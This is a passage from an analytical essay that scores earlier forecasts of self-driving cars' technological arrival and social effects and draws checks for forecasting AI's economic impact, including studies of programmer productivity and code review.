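Uber's account is more positive. On Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said drivers' hourly earnings in Austin had outpaced the rest of the country, although he thought it was "too soon to tell" whether robotaxis had caused the growth there. On the *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), he said bookings had accelerated in San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta, and that the technology would "augment" rather than replace. Uber sells Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta and wants investors to believe that robotaxis are good for its business.

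The two accounts of Austin conflict less than they seem to. The 5.3% fall in pay that Gridwise reported covers the year to July 2025, while Khosrowshahi was discussing July to September. By Gridwise's next report, Austin was no longer among the cities where pay had fallen. Uber's total bookings can also grow while each driver gets fewer trips, if enough new drivers join.

Evidence on drivers' earnings has since become more mixed. Gridwise found that San Francisco drivers earned 16% more in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier. The typical fare stayed at $16.95, but the platforms' fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. The lower fee alone would leave about 10% more of each fare for drivers and other costs. Uber and Lyft may have cut their fees to compete with Waymo, in which case robotaxis helped the drivers who remained. But in Los Angeles, drivers have been working less and earning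 less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

Some former drivers have found work servicing robotaxis. The Rideshare Guy's *Former Lyft Drivers Get Jobs Cleaning the Robotaxis That Replaced Them* describes a Lyft depot in Nashville that cleans, charges and services Waymo's cars. I think the forecast of job losses is still more likely right than wrong, but I rate it "no data" for now. Gridwise cites an S&P Global projection that robotaxis won't overtake human ride-hailing in the United States until about 2041.

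### Public opinion in San Francisco

In September 2023, a month after regulators approved full taxi service in San Francisco, 44% of the city's voters supported driverless passenger cars on its roads and 51% opposed them. By July 2025, support had risen to 67% and opposition had fallen to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. The 2025 poll surveyed 802 voters and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, too small for sampling error to explain the change.

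GrowSF, a local political group, credits familiarity and Waymo's record. Supporters most often said the cars were safer than human drivers. Another likely reason is that Cruise left the streets soon after the first poll, so people were judging a different set of cars in 2025.

In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported by Mass Transit, 42% considered self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. The 42% can't be compared directly with GrowSF's earlier 67%, because GrowSF's question had no option for mixed feelings. If those with mixed feelings in the Chronicle poll had split evenly, about 61% would have been in favour. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one after the power cuts of December 2025.

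San Francisco isn't typical. Most Los Angeles County residents remained sceptical about self-driving cars' safety in the University of Southern California's 2026 survey (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

The well-known travel models predicted neither the resistance nor its decline. Fleet modellers assumed cities would let the cars operate, and surveys measured whether people intended to ride. But much of the opposition came from people who weren't deciding whether to ride, such as firefighters and drivers' unions. Modellers who assumed public acceptance were wrong about San Francisco in 2023 and closer to right in 2025.

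### What the omissions share

Forecasters may have missed these effects partly because they assumed the technology would work perfectly, even when they modeled partial deployment. Fagnant and Kockelman simulated a small fleet, and the International Transport Forum included a partial transition in its Lisbon scenarios, but the cars in both models never failed.

Robotaxis need people to get them out of trouble. Senator Edward Markey's letter to NHTSA (Markey, 2026) describes companies relying on remote staff to guide cars through difficult situations, with policies and staff qualifications that vary widely between them. Firefighters and police also do some of this work, though they never agreed to it.

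Imperfect technology explains the blocked fire engines and the missed hand signals, but not the vandalism or the camera footage. People could still set fire to a robotaxi that drove perfectly, and its cameras would still film the street. The table compares imperfect technology with a second explanation, that forecasters overlooked people who were not part of the trip.

| Effect | Would better technology remove it? | People outside the trip | Treatment in early forecasts |
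|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked emergency crews | Mostly | Firefighters, paramedics | Absent or in passing |
| Missed hand signals | Yes | Police | In passing, as an engineering problem |
| Vandalism | No | Vandals, protesters | Absent or in passing |
| Police use of footage | No | Police, passers-by | Developed by lawyers, not travel forecasters |
| Travel by people who can't drive | No | None | Developed |
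| Lost driving jobs | No | None | Developed |

The second explanation fits better. Travel models cover passengers, vehicles and costs, including the driver's wage, so forecasters wrote about passengers and drivers. The models don't include firefighters or people with traffic cones. Lawyers, who routinely think about the rights of third parties, noticed the surveillance problem early.

Six effects is a small sample, and most are well known because they make dramatic news. It is also easy to find an explanation that fits once the results are known. A fairer test would check whether the early forecasters also overlooked effects that nobody has noticed yet, such as what robotaxis do to street noise or to how safe people feel walking at night.

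## Did social forecasts do better than forecasts of the technology?

Most of the social forecasters assumed that the cars would arrive and work, while engineers, executives and other researchers predicted when that would happen. These forecasts of the technology usually included a date, so they are much easier to check than a forecast that cities will one day need less parking.

### What companies and researchers expected

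*Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, by Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to check forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive. They searched four databases for literature up to September 2022 and read 633 articles and reports in full. A hundred of these gave a date for self-driving passenger cars in the United States or worldwide, but most repeated another source's date. They traced the dates to their origins and found 67 original forecasts from 43 sources. By September 2022, no forecast of mass deployment had come true.

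Agrawal and colleagues also listed 36 forecasts by companies, taken from news articles and press releases, and marked 23 of them as missed. The median company forecast was 4.5 years for selling self-driving cars and 3.5 years for running taxi or delivery services, compared with about six years for the researchers and public bodies. The company list isn't systematic, and journalists are more likely to report a bold date than a cautious one, so the true gap between the two groups may be smaller.

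Part of the gap also seems to come from the groups forecasting different things. Engineers call a car Level 4 if it drives itself within a defined area and set of conditions, as a Waymo does, and Level 5 if it could drive itself anywhere. In the research literature, the median forecast was five years for Level 4 cars to become available, close to the companies' figure, and 13 years for Level 5.

Several more company forecasts have come due since 2022. Intel expected in 2012 that driverless cars would be commercially available by 2022, and Nissan expected in 2016 that they would be on sale by 2025, but families still can't buy one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true by then.

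Forecasts about driverless taxis have done better. In 2017 Renault-Nissan and Microsoft expected them to be available by 2025, and they were, in several American and Chinese cities, though other companies ran them. Zoox was too pessimistic. Agrawal and colleagues list its 2022 forecast that the necessary technology was 20 to 30 years away, but by the end of 2025 Zoox was giving free driverless rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

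### Brin, Urmson, Musk and a panel of experts

In September 2012 California passed a law allowing companies to test self-driving cars on public roads. At the signing, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said "You can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience the technology (eTeknix, *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*). *Google's self-guided car isn't just about automobiles* (Naughton, 2012) described the same event as an announcement that Google intended to bring the cars to market in five years. The accuracy of Brin's forecast depends on whether he meant that people would be able to experience the cars or buy them.

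Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, may not have made the forecast he is famous for in the form people remember. Agrawal and colleagues write that he predicted in 2014 that his son would never need a driving licence, because self-driving would be ubiquitous by 2019. The accounts from 2015 are more modest and don't mention ubiquity. Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) gives his motivation as making sure that his 11-year-old son didn't get a licence in four and a half years. When a journalist asked him that autumn when people might be able to buy a self-driving car, he indicated about four years and said, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license" (Fortune (2015)). His estimate of when people could buy one was too early.

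Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has missed more deadlines than either of them. He predicted in 2013 that Tesla would be making self-driving cars by 2016, and in 2019 that it would make one without a steering wheel or pedals in "probably two years" (Rinehart, 2024, *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*). According to Brooks, Musk promised in October 2025 that Austin would have 500 robotaxis by the end of the year, then cut the target to about 60 in November.

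Experts with less to sell were also too optimistic. Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan-Dearborn surveyed a panel using the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. More than half the panel expected cars with "fail-safe automated freeway driving" to reach the market by 2020, according to the University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014). Underwood told a conference that "2020 is the date for introduction of all these systems" (WardsAuto (2014)). Even conditional automation, which needs a person ready to take over, was still only slowly reaching the market in 2025.

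### A first service or a common car

The size of these errors depends mostly on whether the forecaster meant a first, limited service or a car anyone could own. The table covers seven forecasts of the technology, made from 2012 to 2015, whose target dates have passed. One is by Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, who expected self-driving cars to be available in defined areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford.

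| Forecast | Due | If a robotaxi ride counts | If people must be able to buy the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google (2012): ordinary people experience self-driving | 2017 | About 3 years late | About 9 years late so far |
| Intel (2012): driverless cars commercially available | 2022 | Met | About 4 years late so far |
| Musk, Tesla (2013): Tesla makes self-driving cars | 2016 | Still missed | About 10 years late so far |
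| Nissan (2013): self-driving features on sale | 2020 | Still missed | About 6 years late so far |
| Underwood's panel (2014): automated freeway driving on sale | 2020 | Still missed | Missed |
| Fields, Ford (2015): self-driving cars in defined areas | 2020 | Met | About 6 years late so far |
| Urmson, Google (2015): a self-driving car on sale | 2019 | Still missed | About 7 years late so far |

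Agrawal and colleagues mark Fields's forecast as missed because they treat it as a forecast about private cars. But if being able to take a ride counts as availability, Waymo's Phoenix service, which opened in 2020, matches what Fields described. Brin was also fairly close by that standard, since the first service took eight years instead of five. Nobody on the list was close if the test is a car that families can buy.

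Forecasts of mass use look even worse. Most researchers who predicted self-driving cars' share of all vehicles expected 10–25% by 2030. The United States has about 260 million cars, so even 10% would be 26 million. Waymo has fewer than 4,500. To reach 26 million by the end of 2030, four years away, companies would have to add more than six million self-driving cars a year, so this forecast will almost certainly prove wrong.

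By 2019 Urmson was forecasting early deployment and widespread use separately. He expected "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years, and thought it would be 30 to 50 years before self-driving cars were everywhere, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*. He was right about early deployment, since Waymo had about 300 cars in San Francisco alone in 2024. His forecast for widespread use can't be judged until mid-century.

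### Todd Litman's moving dates

Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research organisation, has been revising the same forecast since 2013. *Ready or waiting?* (Litman, 2014) is an early magazine version, and *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026) is the latest edition.

| | January 2014 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that need no driver go on sale | About 2020 (assumed) | Late 2020s |
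| Share of new cars sold in the 2040s | About 50% | 20–40% |
| Share of all cars in the 2040s | About 30% | 10–20% |
| Share of driving in the 2040s | About 40% | 10–30% |

Litman's starting date has slipped by seven to nine years in just over 12 years, which isn't much better than some of the companies' forecasts. He did call 2020 an assumption, and warned that the cars might not go on sale until the 2030s or 2040s. The figures in the 2026 edition are also slightly inconsistent, because he says elsewhere in it that half of new cars sold could drive themselves by 2045.

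Litman has moved some of his predicted dates earlier. In the February 2020 edition of *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, Litman (2020) expected most effects on traffic, parking and public transport to become significant in the 2050s to 2060s. In the 2026 edition, he changed this to the 2040s to 2060s. He also moved the first benefits, such as independent travel for wealthy people who can't drive, from the 2030s or 2040s to the 2030s.

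Litman predicted much more accurately than the companies how little would have changed by now, because he began with how slowly people replace cars. Automatic transmissions took about five decades to saturate the market, and new vehicle technologies normally take about three decades to reach 90% of the cars on the road. In 2014 he calculated that most driving could be automated by 2035 only if most new cars bought after 2025 drove themselves and people bought new cars at three times the usual rate. Faster progress in the software would not change this calculation.

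It applies less well to robotaxis, though, because people can ride in one without buying it. A Waymo in California that drives 170 miles a day covers about 62,000 miles a year, more than five times as far as the average household car in Schoettle and Sivak's study. Robotaxis could therefore reach a given share of driving well before they reach the same share of cars. Litman still labels the 2020s "development and testing", although Waymo sells half a million rides a week, but his figure of 0% of travel for the decade is correct after rounding.

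Litman is less definite about the effects. He writes in 2026 that "it could go either way" on whether self-driving cars will increase total driving. He then estimates an increase of 10–30% under current policies, which, unlike the first statement, can be tested one day.

Four other specialists gave their views alongside Litman's 2014 article, and they disagreed widely. Jack Opiola, a consultant, thought that cars driving themselves through busy cities without human help was not "going to happen in our lifetimes". He looks wrong, unless remote staff count as human help. Peter Samuel, who ran a website about toll roads, wrongly thought many roads could have faster traffic in much narrower lanes by 2020. Bob Poole of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, doubted that the cars would double motorway capacity or end individual ownership within a decade or two, and so far he has been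 right. Paul Sorensen of RAND expected the cars to encourage sprawl if suburban commuters could sleep on the way to work, and denser cities if people shared driverless taxis. He sensibly told planners to make plans that would work reasonably well either way, but because he allowed for both outcomes, there is little to score.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. They came too late to be included in the combined scores below, but they are unusually useful because they cover both what the cars would do and how cities would respond. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so a pessimist can be graded correct on many events that never happen.

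Four of the predictions show how differently the two kinds have turned out.

| Prediction (2018) | Date given | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and restrictions on weather and time of day | No earlier than 2021 | Brooks says that services with remote help don't count |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere, even if only within a limited area | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something very similar |
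| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a substantial area | No earlier than 2027, and by 2031 | No city appears close |

Brooks wrote that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a San Francisco service that "looks and feels like" the one he had expected no earlier than 2032. In mid-2026 he admitted that he had been "overly optimistic" about the ban on human drivers, because almost no city had considered it (Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). He had expected the technology too late and the response from cities too early. This is the opposite of the companies' mistake, though he is only one forecaster.

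Brooks doesn't accept the first half of that verdict. He argues that a Waymo isn't truly driverless, because remote staff advise it when it gets stuck and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. He says that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no further human control.

Readers have disputed this. In calvinfo's Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one anonymous commenter accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. Another replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, so the figure leaves out remote advice, and that companies keep the frequency of that advice secret. The first commenter then conceded that a car needing help every five or ten minutes wouldn't qualify as Level 4. Brooks says people believe remote advice is given every few miles,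 but Waymo hasn't published the number.

How often the cars need help strongly affects the cost of providing a ride. It has much less effect on whether a passenger takes a robotaxi instead of the bus, so a Waymo should count as self-driving for testing social forecasts. In 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction to allow services with remote operators, but he left the 2032 prediction open. The change makes no difference to the 50-city prediction, which looks right under either definition. If the relaxed definition were applied to the 2032 prediction, he would be wrong by about eight years.

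Even the 50-city prediction is a little less safe than Brooks thought. He declared its outcome early because he expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and didn't believe it could expand fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached 15, so it would need to expand a bit more than threefold, which is still unlikely.

An outside judge doesn't remove the argument over definitions, though one commenter thought prediction markets were better because the forecasters don't mark their own work. A forecasting tournament in 2017–18 asked whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that the crowd settled on 15% and the organisers recorded the answer as yes in March 2018. That gives the crowd a terrible Brier score of 0.72. But the Phoenix service didn't open to the general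 public until 2020, and if the right answer was no, the same forecast gets an excellent score of 0.02.

### The social forecasts in one table

The next table lists the verdicts on the social forecasts from 2010 to 2015. The two public transport forecasts have no name attached because several people held those views. The International Transport Forum's assumption that shared cars replace every bus is part of its Lisbon forecasts, so it has no separate row.

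| Forecast | Direction | Size | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car ownership:** shared cars in Austin (Fagnant and colleagues) | No data | Condition not met | Blank | Right |
| **Car ownership:** family cars (Schoettle and Sivak) | Condition not met | Condition not met | Blank | Condition not met |
| **Pooling:** Manhattan taxis (Santi and colleagues) | Condition not met | Condition not met | Blank | Condition not met |
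| **Traffic:** Lisbon, pooled (International Transport Forum) | Condition not met | Condition not met | Blank | Condition not met |
| **Traffic:** Lisbon, unpooled (International Transport Forum) | Condition not met | Condition not met | Blank | Condition not met |
| **Traffic:** shared cars in a grid city (Fagnant and Kockelman) | Right | Condition not met | Blank | Right |
| **Traffic:** easier travel means more of it (Smith) | Condition not met | Blank | Blank | Condition not met |
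| **Parking:** shared fleet (Zhang and colleagues) | No data | Condition not met | Blank | Right |
| **Parking:** national estimate (Bertoncello and Wee) | Condition not met | Condition not met | No data | Condition not met |
| **Suburban growth:** scattered building (Anderson and colleagues) | Condition not met | Blank | Blank | Condition not met |
| **Suburban growth:** private cars in Seattle (Childress and colleagues) | Condition not met | Condition not met | Blank | Condition not met |
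| **Suburban growth:** shared cars in Seattle (Childress and colleagues) | Condition not met | Condition not met | Blank | Condition not met |
| **Public transport:** more passengers | No data | Blank | Blank | No data |
| **Public transport:** fewer passengers | No data | Blank | Blank | No data |

The social forecasts appear to have done much better than the capability forecasts, but 35 of the 39 parts the social forecasters specified can't be tested yet. The other four are right. All seven capability forecasts are wrong if people must be able to buy the car, and five are wrong if a robotaxi ride counts.

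### Simulations, surveys and scenarios

All four forecasts judged correct came from simulations, but this doesn't show that simulation is the better method. Most of the simulations were of shared fleets, which now exist. The scenarios based on argument were often about self-driving cars owned by families, and those scenarios can't be tested until such cars exist.

The simulations correctly predicted that one robotaxi would make many trips a day, drive empty between customers, and leave for its next job instead of parking. These predictions were also fairly easy, because ordinary taxis had worked this way long before the simulations.

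The simulations' numerical predictions are a harder test, and they were about as accurate as the capability forecasts. Fagnant and Kockelman's estimate of trips per car was about 1.5 times too high, and their estimate of empty driving was about seven times too low. The wait for Brin's first robotaxi service was 1.6 times as long as he expected, and the wait for a car people can buy is already nearly three times as long. The comparison is rough, because miles and years aren't really comparable and the modellers assumed a denser service than Waymo's.

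None of the 14 forecasts came from a survey of whether people would ride in a self-driving car or give up their own, so there is no score for surveys of that kind. Surveys about the technology give some idea of how public expectations changed. The median answer in *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* was 2030. In surveys from 2014 to 2016, 15–22% of respondents thought most cars would be able to drive fully automatically by 2020, but only 3–5% thought so in 2018. People who had heard of Google's car or Tesla's Autopilot gave earlier dates than others, so following news about the technology doesn't seem to have made people more cautious.

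### Conditions and forecasts that cover both outcomes

Many of the social forecasts remain untested because the forecasts of the technology were too optimistic. If carmakers had sold self-driving cars to families by 2020, researchers could by now have checked whether those families owned fewer cars, drove further or moved to distant suburbs. The delay is part of the reason the social forecasts have not been proved wrong.

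A planner needs to know what will happen, not only what would happen if self-driving cars became common. Suppose that in 2014 she saw a 30% chance that shared self-driving cars would carry most trips in her city by 2026, and a 70% chance that they would halve the demand for parking if they did. The chance of both was 21% (0.3 × 0.7). Building fewer garages because of the 70% figure would have been a mistake, even if the parking forecast was sound.

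Some forecasters also covered both outcomes. Chase described a heaven and a hell, the International Transport Forum simulated Lisbon with and without pooling, and Childress and colleagues projected that driving in Seattle would rise in one scenario and fall in another. The Lisbon and Seattle studies are still useful because each result depends on a stated condition, and anyone can check which condition holds. For public transport, by contrast, one group expected more passengers and another expected fewer. One of them will probably be right, but that will be little evidence of how well people can forecast.

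### Changing the rules

The social forecasters' lead depends on the scoring rules. In the next table, "share right" is the number of parts scored right divided by the number scored either right or wrong.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Not yet testable | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules, without ride-hailing evidence | 4 | 0 | 35 | 100% |
| Unmet conditions count as misses | 4 | 28 | 7 | 13% |
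| Drop forecasts with neither a size nor a date | 4 | 0 | 27 | 100% |
| Make both of these changes | 4 | 24 | 3 | 14% |
| Keep only forecasts with a date | 0 | 0 | 4 | None tested |
| Main rules, with ride-hailing evidence | 6 | 3 | 30 | 67% |

The comparable share for the capability forecasts is 0% if only cars that people can buy count, and 29% (two of seven) if robotaxi rides also count.

Counting forecasts with unmet conditions as misses changes the ranking. The social forecasts then score 13%, still ahead of the capability forecasts that score 0% but behind those that score 29%. This rule is harsh because it gives every forecaster a deadline of December 2026, which hardly any of them set. But it suits a reader who wanted to know what cities would be like by now, and the social forecasts were of little help with that.

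Four forecasts give neither a size nor a date: Smith's, Anderson and colleagues', and the two about public transport. None of them was judged correct, so excluding them changes almost nothing. A stricter reader could also exclude forecasts of anything that was already true of taxis, which would leave no correct forecasts.

The main verdicts leave out evidence from Uber and Lyft. Including it would probably make two more parts right, both in the forecast that public transport would lose passengers. It would also make three parts wrong if Santi and colleagues' study is read as a forecast that taxi passengers would share rides, because most declined to. The social forecasts would still do better than the technology forecasts, with 67% right, but they would include a few failures. Excluding ride-hailing therefore makes the social forecasts look slightly better than they otherwise would.

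The biggest difference between the social and technology forecasts is whether they came with dates. Among the social forecasters, only Bertoncello and Wee gave one, 2050. Google made forecasts of both kinds. In 2010 the company was confident that self-driving cars would "transform car sharing, significantly reducing car usage" (Fortune (2010)), but it gave no date, so that forecast can't be late. In 2012 Google's Brin predicted that the technology would arrive within five years, and by 2017 that forecast had proved wrong.

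The fairest comparison is to remove the dates from the seven capability forecasts as well. If a robotaxi ride counts, Brin, Intel and Fields are then right, because people can ride in a self-driving car. The other four concern cars or features that people can buy, and without deadlines they can't be tested yet. With none wrong, the seven have as good a record as the social forecasts.

There is little evidence that social forecasters would have done better if they had set deadlines. In 2016, Lyft's John Zimmer set a deadline for his forecast about car ownership, and the forecast failed. His forecast of the technology also failed. According to Rinehart, he predicted that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars "within five years".

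## What the record implies for forecasts of AI's social effects

This record covers only one technology, and its 14 scored forecasts are not independent tests, because a single delay left nearly all of them untested. Studies of other technologies help show which forecasting errors are typical and which are specific to self-driving cars.

### Forecasts about other technologies

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself.

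Self-driving cars seem to show the opposite, but mostly because so few of the social forecasts can be tested yet. The newest predictions Wise studied were already 36 years old when he published, so probably far fewer of them depended on conditions that had not yet been met. If self-driving cars follow the pattern he found, the social forecasters' score will fall as more of their claims become testable.

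Wise also found that forecasters' accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. The expert panel that expected automated freeway driving by 2020 fits this finding. The telephone is a counterexample, because journalists and reformers predicted that it would defeat crime, while its developers and law enforcement experts did not. But one wrong prediction is much weaker evidence than Wise's comparison.

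Computing may be easier to forecast than transport. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had judges rate these forecasts, and they rated fewer than half as good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included transport. This gives some reason to trust forecasts of AI's capabilities more than forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive. It is little evidence about forecasts of social effects, because the list covered inventions and not how people would use them.

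*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Mullins, who worked on that study, later checked at least 400 long-term forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). She found that they were more accurate than an uninformed guess, and that their predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

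Forecasters do not always overestimate new technology the way the self-driving companies did. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* points out that mobile phones and computers both did better than many people expected. Adding five years to every AI forecast because self-driving cars were late would therefore correct for an error that the AI forecasters may not have made.

Social forecasts can also succeed. A 1982 report on teletext and videotex, systems that sent pages of text to home screens, foresaw much of today's digital world, according to Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world*. But one famous success doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed.

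### Five checks for a forecast about AI

Each of these checks comes from a mistake or a gap in the self-driving forecasts, and all of them apply to AI.

1. Separate what is possible from what people will do. Santi and colleagues showed that a dispatcher could pair nearly all of Manhattan's taxi trips, but most Uber and Lyft customers didn't want to share, even at a discount. If AI could do 60% of an accountant's tasks, a forecaster still has to estimate how many firms will let it.
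2. State the condition and the share of use assumed. Zimmer's forecast that car ownership would all but end by 2025 depended on self-driving rides becoming better and cheaper than owning a car by then, and they didn't. An AI forecast should say how many people or firms must use the technology, and for how much of their work.
3. Model cheaper use as more use. The MIT taxi study left out the extra trips that cheap rides would attract, as Ratti and Rossant later admitted. If AI cuts the cost of a lawyer's letter from $200 to $20, people will send more letters, and somebody will have to answer them.
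4. Describe the years of partial deployment. The simulated fleets never broke down, so they never blocked a fire engine. A forecaster should ask who will deal with an AI system's mistakes while it still makes them.
5. Name the data that would settle it. Nobody has published a measurement of whether robotaxi passengers sell their cars. A forecaster who names a measure, a date and someone who collects the numbers makes this less likely.

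Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity depend heavily on how much of the economy's work they assume AI will affect. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same formula but reached very different conclusions because they chose different inputs (MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers). In simplified form, the formula multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. With illustrative values of 5% and 15%, productivity rises by 0.75%, while with 20% and 30%, it rises by 6%. Readers who see only the final number in a headline can't tell which assumptions produced it.

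AI use at work is also very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers didn't use AI for work even once a month. Another 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. These hours are rough because workers estimated their own savings, but a forecast about "the average worker" would describe hardly any of them.

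### What happened when programmers got AI

Programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so they are a good test case for the checks. They save changes to their code in small bundles called commits. To add changes to a shared project, a developer submits a pull request, which colleagues usually review. A release is a packaged version of the finished software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the week of adoption might have been using it privately. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by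 180% with agents that work on their own.

The table shows what developers produced with all three kinds of tool. The last column divides 1 by the increase to show how many developers it would take to produce the old amount.

| Measure | Output with AI (before = 1) | Developers needed for the old output |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 6% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 36% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 40% |
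| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 67% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 77% |

A forecaster in 2022 who correctly predicted the 180% rise in commits, and reasoned from that alone, would have expected nearly three times as much software, or the same amount from about a third of the developers. But releases rose by only 30%. This is the same mistake as treating the replacement ratio as a forecast of car sales. We can't infer how many developers companies will want from the fact that one developer with AI can write as many lines as 17 without it.

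Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to do the later stages, such as reviewing code and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally, a single stage of production works like this:

Output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

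The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. When AI output and human effort are both 1, total output is 1. If human effort stays at 1, doubling AI output raises total output to 1.21, and even unlimited AI output raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but there is a ceiling whatever the weights are.

In the four app marketplaces the researchers checked, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them.

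He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company from the inside. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked for merged pull requests per engineer to double within 12 months. The company met the target in the tenth month, so a forecast of merged pull requests based on AI capability alone would have done well.

The gain came slowly, though. The announcement changed little. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. The extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

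The reviewers bore most of the burden. Each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of the code than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck across 718 firms. AI agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and the gains didn't fully reach output or employment. The rate of undone changes could still stay flat, as it did at the single company, because reviewers can catch more problems before the code is merged.

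### Putting the programmers through the checks

The forecast of nearly three times as much software starts from the false assumption that writing code is the same as releasing software. A forecaster who had asked what happens to code after someone writes it would have learned that reviewers check it before release.

The overall effect also depends on how many developers use the tools, because the 30% increase applies to those who adopted them. If half of all developers had adopted them, and both halves had previously released equal amounts, total releases would be up by 15%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gains were concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in old systems, so a bank that runs on decades-old software might gain little. The company also put no limit on its developers' AI use, and the researchers consider its results closer to an upper bound than to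 an industry average.

When code took less work to write, the company's developers wrote more of it, using much of their extra capacity for new features and bug fixes. The forecast that a third of the developers would be enough assumes that nobody wants more software. Jobs could still be at risk. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its model Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, and interviews can't separate AI from other reasons to hire fewer people. Still, anyone looking only for mass layoffs would miss an effect on people who haven't been hired yet.

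Like San Francisco's firefighters, the reviewers got extra work because other people adopted the technology. A forecast about partial deployment should have included the reviewers, particularly since code review is an ordinary part of the job and much easier to foresee than a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine.

Conclusions about AI's effect on programming can depend on the data chosen, from a transformation if one counts commits to no effect if one counts the use of new apps. Releases are a better measure of output than either, but Demirer and colleagues don't cover most of the software that companies write for their own use, and they can judge quality only indirectly.

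A 2022 forecast that passed all five checks might have said that if most developers at a company used AI agents for a year, each developer would release 10–60% more software and the time spent on review would rise. The company's release and review records would show whether this happened. The range is easy to choose in hindsight, but software companies already knew that people reviewed code before releasing it, which was reason enough to expect releases to grow more slowly than commits.

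### Where AI differs from self-driving cars

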